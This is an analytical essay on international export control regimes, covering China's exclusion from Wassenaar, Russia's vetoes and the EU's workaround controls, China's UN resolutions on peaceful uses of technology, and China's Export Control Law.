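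In 1972 a Japanese computer firm suggested that Prime Minister Tanaka Kakuei take some computers to Beijing as souvenirs of his visit. His government liked the idea but could not get CoCom's approval, even for the less sophisticated models. CoCom's members had abolished the China Committee that January, and by March 1975 they had removed everything except computers from the differential. The harshest discrimination was long over when Wassenaar began, but China stayed under CoCom's ordinary controls until CoCom closed in March 1994.

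### What Wassenaar changed

CoCom's members kept many of their restrictions in force after 1994, until Wassenaar replaced them in 1996. Russia, whose Soviet predecessor had been CoCom's main target, was a founding member of the new arrangement, but China was not.

The founders also gave up the veto over one another's sales. Under CoCom, a member that wanted to export an embargoed item needed the others to agree. Under Wassenaar, each government decides on its own licences. The arrangement names no target country, but *Export Controls and the Hard Case of China*, a paper from the conservative American think tank the Heritage Foundation, describes Wassenaar's focus as politically isolated states such as Iran, Libya and North Korea. The paper treats China as a different and harder case because it offers Western exporters a larger market than the Soviet Union did.

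These changes greatly affected Chinese buyers of machine tools, the computer-controlled equipment that cuts metal parts for cars, aircraft and weapons. In the mid to late 1990s the US government denied nearly half of the licence applications to export machine tools to China, while European governments approved almost all of theirs, according to the trade magazine American Machinist. The State Department was reluctant to complain, because Wassenaar left each member free to interpret the rules. The magazine wrote from the point of view of an American industry that was losing sales, and its approval rates do not show whether the European machines were equally advanced. Still, a gap that wide could hardly have lasted under CoCom, where the United States could have objected to the European sales.

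On this evidence, Wassenaar in its early years barely restricted China's access to technology that European governments were willing to sell. Yet many people in China still see it as CoCom under another name. Zhao (2013), in the Free University of Berlin paper *Mapping China's Place in Multilateral Export Control Regimes*, calls Wassenaar CoCom's successor and writes that China thought ideology had shaped who belonged to the export control clubs. Pan (2018), in *Looking In and Looking Out*, examines the reasons for China's absence, including the common argument that Western powers use the arrangement to keep high technology from China.

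This view exaggerates the arrangement's power, but it has some basis. In 2018, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC ordered a lithography machine from ASML. CoCom's rules would have let Washington block the sale outright. Under Wassenaar, Washington had to press the Dutch government to refuse a licence, but to SMIC the difference may have seemed small.

### Five rounds of dialogue

Chinese officials used to criticise the export control regimes as exclusive and discriminatory. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, they dropped this criticism in the December 2003 nonproliferation white paper and promised more "consultations and exchanges" with four of the regimes, including Wassenaar.

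Anthony and Bauer report that Wassenaar's members made the first approach, contacting China in late 2003 to set up a regular bilateral dialogue, and that the two sides met in Beijing for two days in April 2004. That October, China and ten other non-member governments sent officials to Wassenaar's first outreach seminar, in Vienna. *The Wassenaar Arrangement* (2010), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists four more rounds of dialogue, in May 2005, June 2006, December 2007 and November 2008.

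China and the Wassenaar Arrangement discussed the principles behind controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, the control lists, and good licensing practice. The ministry wrote that the two sides had learned from each other's experience and that China was not a member. The 2021 white paper in China Daily reports five rounds of talks with the missile regime as well, but says they focused on China's accession, which it does not mention in connection with Wassenaar.

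The Chinese government's descriptions of the relationship have changed little. In a 2004 statement that Zhao quotes, the Foreign Ministry said China was "open to dialogues and exchanges" with Wassenaar. That December the government's defence white paper, *China's National Defense in 2004* (China Daily, 2004), reported that China had joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, applied to the missile regime, and "established a dialogue mechanism" with Wassenaar. The 2021 white paper still counted five rounds of talks, so the formal talks had evidently stopped thirteen years earlier, though its account of them gives no reason.

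By 2021 the government was also asking for broader changes to export control mechanisms. The same white paper called for them to be "just and open" and to have a more diverse membership, a position China was then promoting at the United Nations. In November 2024 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that China had encouraged Wassenaar and the other regimes it had not joined to remain technical bodies and to keep their promises not to interfere with peaceful trade. In these statements China complained about how the regimes behave but did not ask to join them.

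### Whether China ever asked to join

Published accounts disagree about whether China wanted to join Wassenaar. According to Pan, China was willing to join at various times, but the members did not accept it because it could not meet the requirements, and it lost interest after "repeated failures". Zhao also says China was willing to join around 2004, though the official statement he quotes offers only dialogue.

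Sources from the time suggest instead that China did not apply to Wassenaar. Early in 2004, Kerr and Boese reported that China was seeking to join two regimes, the nuclear and missile groups. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research centre, recorded in its review of that year that China had applied to the missile regime but had only held consultations with Wassenaar. Anthony and Bauer list China among the missile regime's applicants. Their chapter also names six countries that had applied to Wassenaar but were not admitted at the 2004 plenary. China is not one of them, though the passage is mainly about countries joining the European Union. The diplomatic source in The Star's report said that China had never applied.

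The Chinese government has also acknowledged a failed application. It mentioned its bid for the missile regime in a 2004 white paper and again in 2021, years after the bid had stalled. If it had formally applied to Wassenaar, it would have had little reason to leave that out of the same passages.

A formal application therefore seems unlikely. But Pan and the diplomatic source could both be right if Chinese officials asked privately about membership and learned that an application would fail. Ioannis Anastasakis, a Greek air force colonel who chaired Wassenaar's expert group, gave this some support in 2004. He wrote in *China inside Nuclear Suppliers Group*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, that China had opened talks with the regimes partly to meet the criteria for candidacy, "or at the very least achieve a common understanding". Wassenaar's own statements do not show whether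 China applied. The Wassenaar Arrangement (2018), for instance, reported that members had reviewed several pending applications but did not say whose.

There is even less evidence that a member government proposed admitting China. The closest is Anastasakis's remark that admission to the nuclear group gave China something like a passport to the other regimes, but that was his own opinion. The United States had openly encouraged China to join the nuclear and missile groups, but no comparable American request or promise on Wassenaar is on record.

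### Why China stayed out

One explanation is that China wanted to buy much of what Wassenaar controls. In the European Union's combined control list, each entry's number shows which regime it came from, and RUSI explains that entries ending in 000 to 099 are Wassenaar controls. These include chipmaking equipment (3B001) and the most capable machine tools (2B001). Joining would have required China to endorse a list that other governments were using to block its purchases.

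This would have been embarrassing, but it might not have hurt China. Other governments could refuse those sales whether or not China joined, and any member can block additions to the list. China did join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose dual-use list also includes machine tools. But that group focuses mainly on buyers who might be trying to build a nuclear bomb, which China already has. Wassenaar deals with conventional military power, where the United States was worried about China itself.

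The timing also counts against this explanation, at least for the early years. The list already covered advanced electronics and machine tools in 2004, yet China still held talks with Wassenaar for almost five years. The explanation fits later years better. Pan writes that China saw little benefit in membership as its own industry developed, and the dispute over ASML's machine later showed how much a listed item could matter to China.

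The entry criteria were a more immediate obstacle. According to Anthony and Bauer, a candidate had to make or export arms or industrial equipment, have sound nonproliferation policies, and operate "fully effective export controls". In December 2003, as the contacts with China were beginning, the members agreed to also consider whether a candidate used Wassenaar's lists in its national controls.

China easily met the condition about producing arms, and it had revised its controls on advanced conventional weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. But its controls matched Wassenaar's dual-use list less closely than they matched the nuclear and missile lists. China would also have struggled to show that its controls were fully effective. In 2004 the missile regime's members were questioning its licensing of exports to Iran, and the United States was sanctioning NORINCO, one of China's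 main arms manufacturers. As a member, China would also have had to notify the others of certain arms deliveries, a requirement they had just extended to small arms. Its later reluctance to give notice of its missile launches suggests that it might not have welcomed this.

Even so, the criteria left members plenty of room for judgement. Russia was a founding member of Wassenaar even though American officials accused Russian entities of helping Iran's missile programme. Whether members judge a country's controls to be effective enough depends partly on how much they want that country to join.

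Many Wassenaar members had reasons not to want China to join. The European Union had maintained an arms embargo on China since June 1989, after the Tiananmen killings. The embargo did not legally prevent EU governments from accepting China into an export control group, but it would have been awkward to invite China to help set standards for responsible arms sales while refusing to sell it arms. Anastasakis thought that if China took part in all the regimes, the EU would find it very hard to keep the embargo. He welcomed that prospect, but any government that wanted to keep the embargo could have seen it as a reason to refuse China.

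When the EU was considering whether to lift its arms embargo on China, Nicholas Burns, a senior State Department official, argued that the United States and the EU "must align and strengthen our export control regimes" to limit sales to China that endangered their security, SpaceNews reported. The United States saw export controls partly as a way to slow China's military growth, so it was unlikely to give China a veto over Wassenaar's lists.

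The members never voted on admitting China, so the evidence for this explanation is circumstantial, but the explanation fits the years of dialogue best. In October 2004, six months after the first Wassenaar talks, the missile regime's members failed to agree on China's bid. Many of the same governments belonged to Wassenaar, so Chinese officials could reasonably have expected the same result there. They could learn how the arrangement worked and avoid a second public refusal by continuing to talk without applying. The weaknesses in China's controls would have given reluctant members a respectable reason to refuse.

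China would have even less to gain by applying now. India joined Wassenaar in 2017 and could block a Chinese application, as could the United States or any other member. Since Russia began obstructing changes to the control lists after 2022, some members have agreed on new chip controls outside the arrangement, where China could not veto them even as a member of Wassenaar.

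## Russia's blocking inside Wassenaar and the controls agreed without it

Russia is the best available case for judging the drawbacks of admitting a rival to one of these clubs. It helped found the Wassenaar Arrangement in 1996, when its relations with the West were fairly good, and it also belongs to the nuclear and missile groups. According to SIPRI, the regimes grew and consolidated through the 2000s and 2010s with Russia as a member. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, most of the other members sided with Ukraine, but Russia kept its seat and its veto.

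### What one objection does

Under Wassenaar's consensus rule, one member's objection keeps a new item off the control list, and the country that proposed it has to wait a year for the next plenary. Adding an item can take up to three years, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank.

The consensus rule can block many proposals even when members rarely object. Suppose each of the 42 members objects to 1 percent of proposals, independently of the others. The chance that nobody objects to a given proposal is 0.99 to the 42nd power, or about 66 percent, so about a third of proposals would fail. If each member objected to 2 percent, only about 43 percent would pass. A single member that objected to everything would block every proposal.

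Real members rewrite proposals to satisfy doubters rather than objecting at random, so a group of cooperative governments probably passes more than 66 percent of them. But rewriting only helps with a member that is willing to compromise. A member may also be determined to block proposals on some subjects and relaxed about others. The pass rate then falls to zero on the subjects it blocks and hardly changes on the rest, which is roughly what seems to have happened with Russia.

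### How firm the evidence is

The public record of blocked proposals is thin. The Wassenaar Arrangement's statement on its 2025 plenary lists what the members agreed but does not mention any failed proposals or who opposed them.

The early evidence of Russian blocking was second-hand. Brockmann and Héau, in *The multilateral export control regimes*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook covering 2023, write that Russia "reportedly" blocked American proposals to control certain quantum technologies, citing a public talk by Alan Estevez, then the US under secretary of commerce responsible for export controls. On chipmaking equipment, they had only a prediction from the Dutch trade minister, who said when announcing national controls in March 2023 that consensus in Wassenaar was unlikely because Russia might block a proposal.

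European officials later became more direct about Russia's role. In a January 2024 white paper, the European Commission still referred to reports of Russian blocking, according to the National Law Review (2026). That May, EU ministers spoke of controls whose formal adoption was "blocked by Russia", and the EU's trade commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, repeated the phrase with approval in Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024). By September 2025 the Commission was stating it as fact in the memorandum attached to its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), which says that the regimes made few list changes in 2024 because of "the behaviour of Russia".

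Every EU state except Cyprus belongs to Wassenaar, so the Commission can draw on governments that took part in its discussions. Those governments also have reasons to blame Russia, but SIPRI's researchers, who often criticize Western conduct in the regimes, reach the same conclusion. They write that Wassenaar has failed to adopt several major proposals since 2022 and call Russia's veto arguably the regimes' most serious problem.

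It is well established that Russia has blocked several additions to the list, but less clear how many, or whether Russia was always the only obstacle. The EU members, the United States, Britain, Japan, Canada, Australia and Norway, which make up at least 32 of the 42 members, have since introduced controls on some of the contested technologies. It is unclear whether India, Turkey or South Africa would have agreed to the same entries in Wassenaar, because a government with doubts can stay quiet if it knows that Russia will object anyway.

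Brockmann and Héau report that Russia has also prevented the clubs from agreeing on chairs and public statements. The nuclear and missile groups both failed to agree on a plenary statement in 2022 and 2023, and Brazil chaired both groups at once because so few countries were acceptable to Russia. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* claims that Russia has kept Montenegro out of Wassenaar, but the Geopost is a minor outlet, and the claim needs better confirmation.

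### Matching controls outside the arrangement

Wassenaar members have always been free to control more than its list requires. From 2023, and especially in 2024, some adopted similar national rules on quantum computers, advanced chips and chipmaking machines. These are like-minded controls, meaning matching national controls that some members of a regime agree on outside its consensus procedure. France introduced its rules in February 2024, Britain in March and Canada in June, and the Netherlands, Japan and Norway added more that autumn.

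The United States gave other governments a reason to match its controls by making it easier for their companies to buy American equipment. On 6 September 2024 it published new controls with a licence exception, which lets American firms export the controlled goods without an individual licence to countries that have equivalent controls. The exception covered 24 technologies. According to CSIS, eleven countries (nine in Europe, plus Japan and Australia) qualified for at least some of these.

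National lists worked less well inside the European Union, because goods move freely between its member states. If France required a licence to export a quantum computer and a neighbouring country did not, a dealer could send the computer to the neighbour and export it from there. EU law partly addresses this by allowing, but not requiring, a member state to demand a licence for an item on another member's national list. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reports that the Commission published an updated compilation of these lists in July 2026 to make this easier. The lists also differed in wording, legal form and coverage, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' briefing *EU updates dual-use control list*.

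A single EU list would close the gap, but the Commission could not freely choose what to put on it. Article 17(1) of the EU's dual-use regulation lets the Commission add items in line with commitments that the member states have accepted "as members of" the export control regimes, or under treaties. Normally that meant changes the regimes had adopted, so a Russian veto in Wassenaar also kept an item off the EU's list. The January 2024 white paper proposed letting the Commission add an item that Wassenaar had not adopted, if all the member states confirmed that they had accepted a commitment to control it.

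The member states gave that confirmation on 23 May 2025. The Commission adopted the new list on 8 September, and neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member governments, used its right to object. The list took effect on 15 November, just under six months after the commitments.

The legal argument is a little strained, because it treats a promise that Wassenaar failed to adopt as one that governments accepted as Wassenaar members, and Cyprus is not a member. But no EU institution blocked it, and the Commission evidently means to continue. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) cites these extra commitments among the reasons for the Commission to keep the power to amend the list for another five years.

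The EU put the items that Wassenaar had not adopted into a new "500 series" of EU-only entries, so that exporters can tell them apart from the regimes' own entries. For example, entry 4A506 covers quantum computers and 2B510 covers certain machines for 3D-printing metal alloys, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Revises Dual-Use List*. EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025), published shortly before the British change, reported that Britain would adopt similar entries from 16 December 2025. Norway is outside the EU but uses the EU list as one of its own, so the entries should apply there too (Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026)).

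### A data-centre chip under the 2026 list

On 15 April 2026 the member states told the Commission that they had accepted a second set of commitments. The resulting update was published on 19 November and took effect the next day. It mainly concerns chips for data centres and the tools that make advanced chips.

The 2025 list already controlled chips with a total processing performance (TPP), a measure of peak computing power, of at least 6,000. The new entries also cover chips designed for data centres that have a TPP from 1,600 up to 6,000 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. That area includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in modern chips, so memory in the same package does not count.

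A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,400 and an applicable die area of 400 square millimetres, for example, has a performance density of 6.0 (2,400 divided by 400), just above the threshold. The new entry covers this chip, but the 2025 entry did not, because its TPP is well below 6,000. If the designer spread the same performance over 410 square millimetres, the density would fall to about 5.85 and the new entry would not cover the chip. It also would not cover a chip with the original figures that was designed for something other than a data centre. The density test presumably exists because a buyer can combine many small, efficient chips to do the work of a few large ones.

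The update also covers computers and electronic assemblies that contain such chips, several kinds of equipment used with extreme ultraviolet lithography, and two types of machine for cleaning silicon wafers. It loosened one rule by removing the know-how for developing, producing or using quantum computers from the general technology entry, though controls remain on the technology for their key components.

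Russia's veto did not protect it from these controls. EU sanctions ban exports to Russia of everything on the EU's dual-use list, so the ban automatically covered each new entry in the 500 series. The veto does still keep these items off the Wassenaar list, which binds members such as India and Turkey politically and which many non-members copy.

### What the members can still agree

Russia has agreed to some new export controls since 2022. In 2023, Wassenaar added controls on equipment used to make certain electronic components, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group added new processes for producing heavy water to its trigger list. Both decisions needed Russia's consent. Some commentators describe Wassenaar as close to dead, and Mondaq's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* says that Russia has "consistently vetoed" additions since 2022, but both claims are too strong.

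The members also agreed on many changes in 2025. They revised or clarified entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater cameras and lights that they no longer considered militarily significant.

Many of the changes loosened controls. In the part of the EU's November 2026 update that reflects the regimes' decisions, the general power threshold for one common class of industrial laser rises from 1 to 2 kilowatts. The threshold above which rechargeable battery cells need a licence rises from 350 to 500 watt-hours per kilogram. Such changes are useful because they give officials more time to spend on dangerous goods. But it is easier to get Russia to agree to loosen controls on a common laser than to restrict sales of a new chip.

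The Australia Group, the only one of the four larger regimes without Russia, recently tightened its rule on machines that assemble DNA and RNA. The rule now covers machines able to build chains longer than 500 bases, instead of 1,500. Wassenaar has struggled to make this kind of change to its controls on fast-moving technologies. This one case is only weak evidence that Russia's absence helps, because the Australia Group also has a narrower subject, on which its members may find it easier to agree.

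Wassenaar has also remained useful for developing controls it could not adopt. SIPRI points out that members discussed controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and 3D printing there before adopting them at home. Much of the drafting took place in expert meetings, before the controls were vetoed.

Russia is not the only cause of the arrangement's troubles. In March 2025 the US Department of Commerce reportedly restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply cut their contact with foreign governments. American officials had been the main advocates of stronger chip controls, so their absence could slow the work even if Russia stopped objecting.

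### Whether to replace the arrangement

In January 2024, American and European officials began discussing a "Wassenaar minus one", an arrangement that would either exclude Russia or carry on without it.

Expelling or suspending Russia would be the most direct solution, but Wassenaar has no procedure for it, and any such decision would need the agreement of all 42 members, including Russia. CSIS also warns that other members might leave in protest. If India were among them, the arrangement would be a much weaker standard for the rest of the world.

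Members could instead drop the consensus rule and let a large majority change the list. This is the better remedy in principle because it would also deal with any future obstructor, but it fails for the same reason, since Russia would have to agree to give up its veto. Other members might refuse too, because small or non-aligned states have little influence over the United States in these meetings apart from their veto.

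A third proposal is to found a new group of like-minded states. Researchers and former officials, most of them American, have called for such a fifth regime since at least early 2023. Nobody could veto its creation, and the founders could write better rules. But many countries' laws refer to Wassenaar's lists, and the EU's workaround depends on its member states belonging to the existing regimes. If they left Wassenaar for a new group, the Commission might need new legislation to keep the 500 series up to date. European governments also fear that a new group would openly target China and provoke retaliation, which is a reasonable worry given how China has responded to American chip controls. By June 2026 SIPRI judged that these proposals had gained little traction.

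Governments have taken the remaining option, which is to stay in Wassenaar and add matching controls outside it. This has the fewest drawbacks and needs nobody's permission. It was also fairly quick once the Europeans had settled on a method. About three years passed between the first blocked proposals and the 500 series, but an ordinary Wassenaar addition can take that long too.

The weaknesses of controls agreed outside Wassenaar emerge gradually. Without a common text, exporters face lists that differ from country to country, and a buyer refused in one country may find a supplier in another. The American licence exception also works only if officials know which countries have companies able to make the goods. The controls may also lose legitimacy, because Wassenaar's list names no target, whereas Brockmann and Héau observe that the newer arrangements for chipmaking equipment have tended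 to follow the American approach of targeting China. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* nonetheless finds that a growing number of states adopted such controls in 2025, and that nobody seriously tried to dismantle the regimes.

SIPRI instead suggests that members consider bringing China further into the regimes, for instance by reviewing its "pending applications", in the hope that China would then align its export controls with the agreed lists. It counts one to Wassenaar among these, although the stronger evidence is that China never applied there. SIPRI concedes that the idea is highly challenging at present. Admitting China to Wassenaar would give a veto to the country that American chip controls are chiefly meant to restrain, and the other members would have no way to revoke it. China has blocked little in the Nuclear Suppliers Group apart from India's admission, but this is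 only partly reassuring, because Russia also let most technical changes through in Wassenaar and objected to the ones that the other members cared about most.

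## China's campaign at the United Nations over export control clubs

China has no vote in Wassenaar, the missile regime or the Australia Group. In the UN General Assembly it has one of 193 votes and no country has a veto, so a proposal that Western governments dislike can pass if enough developing countries support it. In 2021 China proposed a resolution there that criticised export control arrangements. Li (2021) writes in the People's Daily Online report *First Committee Adopts Chinese Resolution* that it was the first arms control resolution in almost 30 years that China had proposed at the United Nations and seen adopted. The Assembly has now adopted four versions of the resolution, the latest in December 2026.

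These resolutions are recommendations, so they cannot change a control list or admit a country to a club. But China can cite them as evidence that most countries share its view of how export controls should work.

### What the resolution asks for

The first version of the resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021), recognises an "inalienable right of all States" to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific information for peaceful purposes. It takes much of this wording from Article IV of the NPT, but applies it to every state and every technology, while Article IV covers only the treaty's parties and only nuclear energy.

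The main request, which is milder, is for governments to take practical steps to promote this trade and not to keep restrictions that conflict with obligations they have accepted. It is "without prejudice" to their duty to prevent proliferation, so a government that refuses a sale because it fears a weapons programme can still claim to comply.

The preamble's language on the clubs is much tougher. It refers to "non-proliferation control arrangements" without naming any, but the phrase plainly covers the supplier regimes. It says these arrangements should be transparent and "open to participation by all States", and should not restrict developing countries' access to the peaceful technology they need for sustainable development. It also says that universal, negotiated agreements are the best way to deal with proliferation.

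Taken literally, open participation would end the supplier regimes as they now work. If any state could join, members would have to share their refusal notices and intelligence with the buyers they were worried about. Open participation would also have let India into the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and China's resistance to India's entry is hard to reconcile with the text it was promoting at the United Nations.

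### How the wording changed

The text has changed, though the title has stayed the same. The table compares the first three versions on the passages that matter most for the clubs.

| Subject | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may take part in control arrangements | "open to participation by all States" | Unchanged | "inclusive, in line with their respective mandates" |
| Limits on goods that developing countries need | No restrictions | Unchanged | No "undue" restrictions |
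| Complaint about current practice | Undue restrictions on developing countries persist | Unchanged | Restrictions on all member states are increasing, and some are unlawful coercion |
| Next step | A report by the Secretary-General | More dialogue | More dialogue, perhaps leading to guiding principles |

The 2021 text had recognised the right to exchange technology "in accordance with relevant international obligations". The UN General Assembly (2022) dropped those words from that clause but kept similar ones in another. It also welcomed proposals to strengthen technical cooperation at the IAEA and to carry out the articles on peaceful cooperation in the biological and chemical weapons conventions. These proposals would work through treaties open to every state, the approach China says it prefers.

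In the third version, the UN General Assembly (2024) called for the clubs to be "inclusive" rather than open to everyone. "Inclusive" is vaguer, and a club can defend almost any admission rule as part of its mandate. The Nuclear Suppliers Group could argue that its mandate is to support the NPT, which would justify keeping India out. China may have wanted to remove the contradiction between calling for open clubs and opposing India's admission, or to win over countries that had abstained. The Assembly voted on a revised draft, which suggests some bargaining over the wording.

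But the 2024 text was harsher about the restrictions. It condemned "unilateral coercive measures that violate international law" and attempts to impose them through control arrangements. Governments at the United Nations generally use the quoted phrase for sanctions. The text also criticized restrictions on member states in general, not only those on developing countries. By then the United States and several allies had introduced matching controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them. Few developing countries could use an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, so the new wording fits China's own complaint about those controls better than it fits most developing countries' needs.

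### Who voted for it

The UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved the first draft on 3 November 2021. The full Assembly then put off its vote until its budget committee had reported on the cost, according to a United Nations account of the session. On 24 December the Assembly adopted the resolution by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. It adopted the second version on 7 December 2022. Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, said the draft had gained wider support in committee that year, according to Xinhua's *First Committee Again Adopts China's "Peaceful Uses" Resolution*. The Assembly adopted the third version on 2 December 2024 by 105 votes to 53, with 24 abstentions, according to its record.

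Between 2021 and 2024, the resolution gained 27 votes in favour, while the number against stayed the same. Abstentions fell by 8, and the number of countries that did not vote fell from 30 to 11. Some of the new support may reflect better attendance, since the first vote took place on Christmas Eve. Even so, the share of all UN members voting in favour rose from about 40 percent to more than half.

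The United States and most of its allies were among the 53 countries that voted against the 2021 resolution. Four of the 48 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the largest of the clubs, sponsored it (China, Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan). That left at most 44 members to oppose it, so at least nine of the opponents must have come from outside the group.

The list of 27 sponsors published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs shows that the clubs' members were divided. One sponsor, Kazakhstan, is a club member that also follows the lists of two clubs it has not joined, and it voted for all of the first three versions. Evidently a government can accept the clubs' controls and still think more countries should have a say in them. Pakistan, which was seeking admission to the nuclear group, was also a sponsor. Most of the others, including Burundi, Chad, Kiribati and Vanuatu, export little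 or none of the technology that the clubs control.

### China's case against the clubs

By Li's account, when Geng Shuang, China's deputy ambassador to the United Nations, presented the first draft, he said that governments had created the regimes with good intentions but often abused them. He said this disrupted normal trade and scientific cooperation, and that many developing countries had suffered as a result. He did not ask countries to abolish the regimes, and his criticism was milder than the older Chinese charge that the regimes were Western cartels.

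In 2022 China's representative, Li Song, told the First Committee that governments had paid too little attention to unreasonable restrictions on developing countries, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Considers Constraints on Dual-Use Technology Exports*. He said that a vote for the resolution was a vote for multilateralism and did not mean taking sides. Pakistan, Cuba and Egypt spoke in support.

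The second part of China's case is that all countries, especially developing ones, should be able to take part in writing export control rules, as its Ministry of Foreign Affairs says in its 2024 account of the regimes. The ministry credits the non-aligned countries with the demand for universal agreements, and the first three versions of the resolution all include that demand in almost the same words. Non-aligned states had been making this complaint against the Australia Group since the 1980s, and China gave it new prominence.

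This part of the case is stronger than the claim about harm, because belonging to the treaties gives a country no say in the clubs' rules. None of the first three versions names a civilian project that a refused licence had stopped. Some sponsors are also poor examples of wrongly refused buyers. Pakistan had used imported equipment in its nuclear weapons programme, and Syria had admitted in 2013 to possessing chemical weapons, so a supplier would have had good reason to examine orders from either country closely.

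### The Western reply

Western governments reply, as the Australia Group's members did to the non-aligned states, that the clubs help countries carry out treaties they have already accepted. On this view, the resolution would weaken the treaties it praises. The resolution never defines an "undue" restriction, so any buyer who is refused an export could use it to accuse the supplier of breaking an international norm.

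This is a good defence of the nuclear, chemical and biological controls. It is weaker for the missile regime because no treaty bans missiles, though UN Security Council Resolution 1540 does require states to control exports related to the delivery of weapons of mass destruction. It hardly works for Wassenaar's controls on advanced computers and chips, which rest mainly on the members' judgement of their own security. But China's resolution is also a weak case against the chip controls, because it urges governments to drop restrictions that conflict with their obligations, and no arms control treaty obliges anyone to sell chips.

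A universal body would also find it hard to do the clubs' work. Resolution 1540 applies to every state but contains no control list. Wassenaar's 42 members already struggle to reach consensus on adding items to their list, and 193 states would probably struggle more. If they decided by majority vote instead, buyers would greatly outnumber suppliers.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, whose parties have agreed on schedules of chemicals and rules for trading in them, shows that nearly universal control lists are possible. But the parties did not amend those schedules until 2019, 22 years after the convention took effect, while the Australia Group revises its lists far more often. A universal list might have more legitimacy than a club's, but it would probably fall behind the technology.

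### What followed the votes

The 2021 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect and report governments' views, including examples of undue restrictions. The United Nations published the replies in a 78-page report in 2022. The United States, Britain and the European Union all contributed, and the American reply took up about six pages. The resolution did not ask the Secretary-General to judge between the views, so the report could not settle which restrictions were undue.

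The next resolution only "took note" of the report and encouraged governments to keep talking. In October 2024, before the third vote, China circulated its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution "Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses"* (2024), which said the aim was to strengthen the role of the United Nations and to promote nonproliferation and peaceful uses together. The resolution adopted that December suggested that governments might draw up guiding principles, but did not set up a working group to write them or give a deadline.

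The First Committee approved the fourth version at the end of October 2026. According to Yicai's *Chinese Resolution on Peaceful Uses of Technology Wins Broad International Support* (2026), the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said the resolution would strengthen the role of the United Nations and urge countries to avoid restrictions that conflict with their obligations. She also called it a priority for the Global Security Initiative, a Chinese diplomatic programme launched in 2022.

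The full Assembly adopted it on 4 December, Beijing time. According to the Xinhua report *Promoting Peaceful Uses of Technology Is the Will of the People* (Wan and Cao, 2026), another spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said it had again passed with a large vote, but he gave no figures. He said the text made specific demands for lifting undue restrictions. He also mentioned the rapid development of artificial intelligence and criticised countries that used export controls to build a technological "iron curtain".

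### Why China did not found a rival club

China has remained a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group throughout this campaign. According to the ministry's 2024 account, China promotes changes to the group's guidelines and control lists to deal with risks from new technology, and supports the group's outreach to non-members. China took its complaint to the United Nations, where it had more support, rather than trying to found a rival club.

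China's campaign has been somewhat moderate. The resolution accepts that proliferation is a threat, and China softened the passage on membership in 2024, when its dispute with Washington over chips was getting worse. China also stayed in the nuclear group rather than leaving in protest, and kept following the lists of the clubs that had not admitted it.

But China lost little by staying in the nuclear group and not founding a rival regime. Leaving the group would have meant giving up its veto over India's admission, and there were few suppliers to recruit for a rival. Russia already belonged to three of the four larger clubs, where it had a veto of its own, and Belarus and Kazakhstan belonged to the nuclear group. Most of the other sponsors could have offered a rival club little except their names, although in the General Assembly their votes counted as much as any major supplier's.

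It is also unclear what purpose a rival supplier regime would have served. A government that thinks the existing rules are too strict can sell more without forming a new club, as China did with missile parts. A rival regime would mainly help suppliers that wanted to withhold something of their own, but the resolution calls for fewer restrictions rather than different ones.

For these reasons, the absence of a counter-club is weak evidence that China is patient when others exclude it. The timing also suggests that the campaign was a response more to the spread of American-led technology controls than to China's exclusion from the clubs. It began seventeen years after the missile regime put off China's application, and Chinese speakers emphasised access to emerging technology from the start.

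## China's own export controls

While China was asking the General Assembly for fewer restrictions on technology, it was adding restrictions of its own. It had written its earlier export rules to meet nonproliferation pledges and taken much of their content from the supplier regimes' lists. Since 2020 it has brought those rules under one law that also lets it retaliate against other countries. It has used its new powers mainly on minerals that foreign makers of chips, cars and weapons can hardly buy elsewhere.

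### The law and the blacklists

The State Council released a first draft of the Export Control Law for comment in June 2017, and the legislature passed the law on 17 October 2020 after three readings, according to NPC Observer's *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China*. The government had long wanted to bring powers held by separate ministries under one national law, as the Congressional Research Service's *China Issues New Export Control Law and Related Policies* (2020) explains.

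The order of the law's purposes changed during drafting. LexisNexis' *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China (Draft)* begins with "fulfilling international obligations such as nonproliferation" and puts state security second. The final text, the National People's Congress' *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), puts national security first. This change proves little by itself, and the law still covers nonproliferation.

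Article 48 departs more clearly from the practice of supplier regimes, whose members refuse a sale because of what the buyer might do with the goods. It lets China take equivalent measures against a country that "abuses" export controls in a way that endangers China's security and interests, according to China Justice Observer (2020). China can therefore refuse a sale because of what the buyer's government has done to China. The Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo reported at the time that the law gave Beijing more room to retaliate against the Trump administration, which was then taking action against Huawei, SMIC and TikTok.

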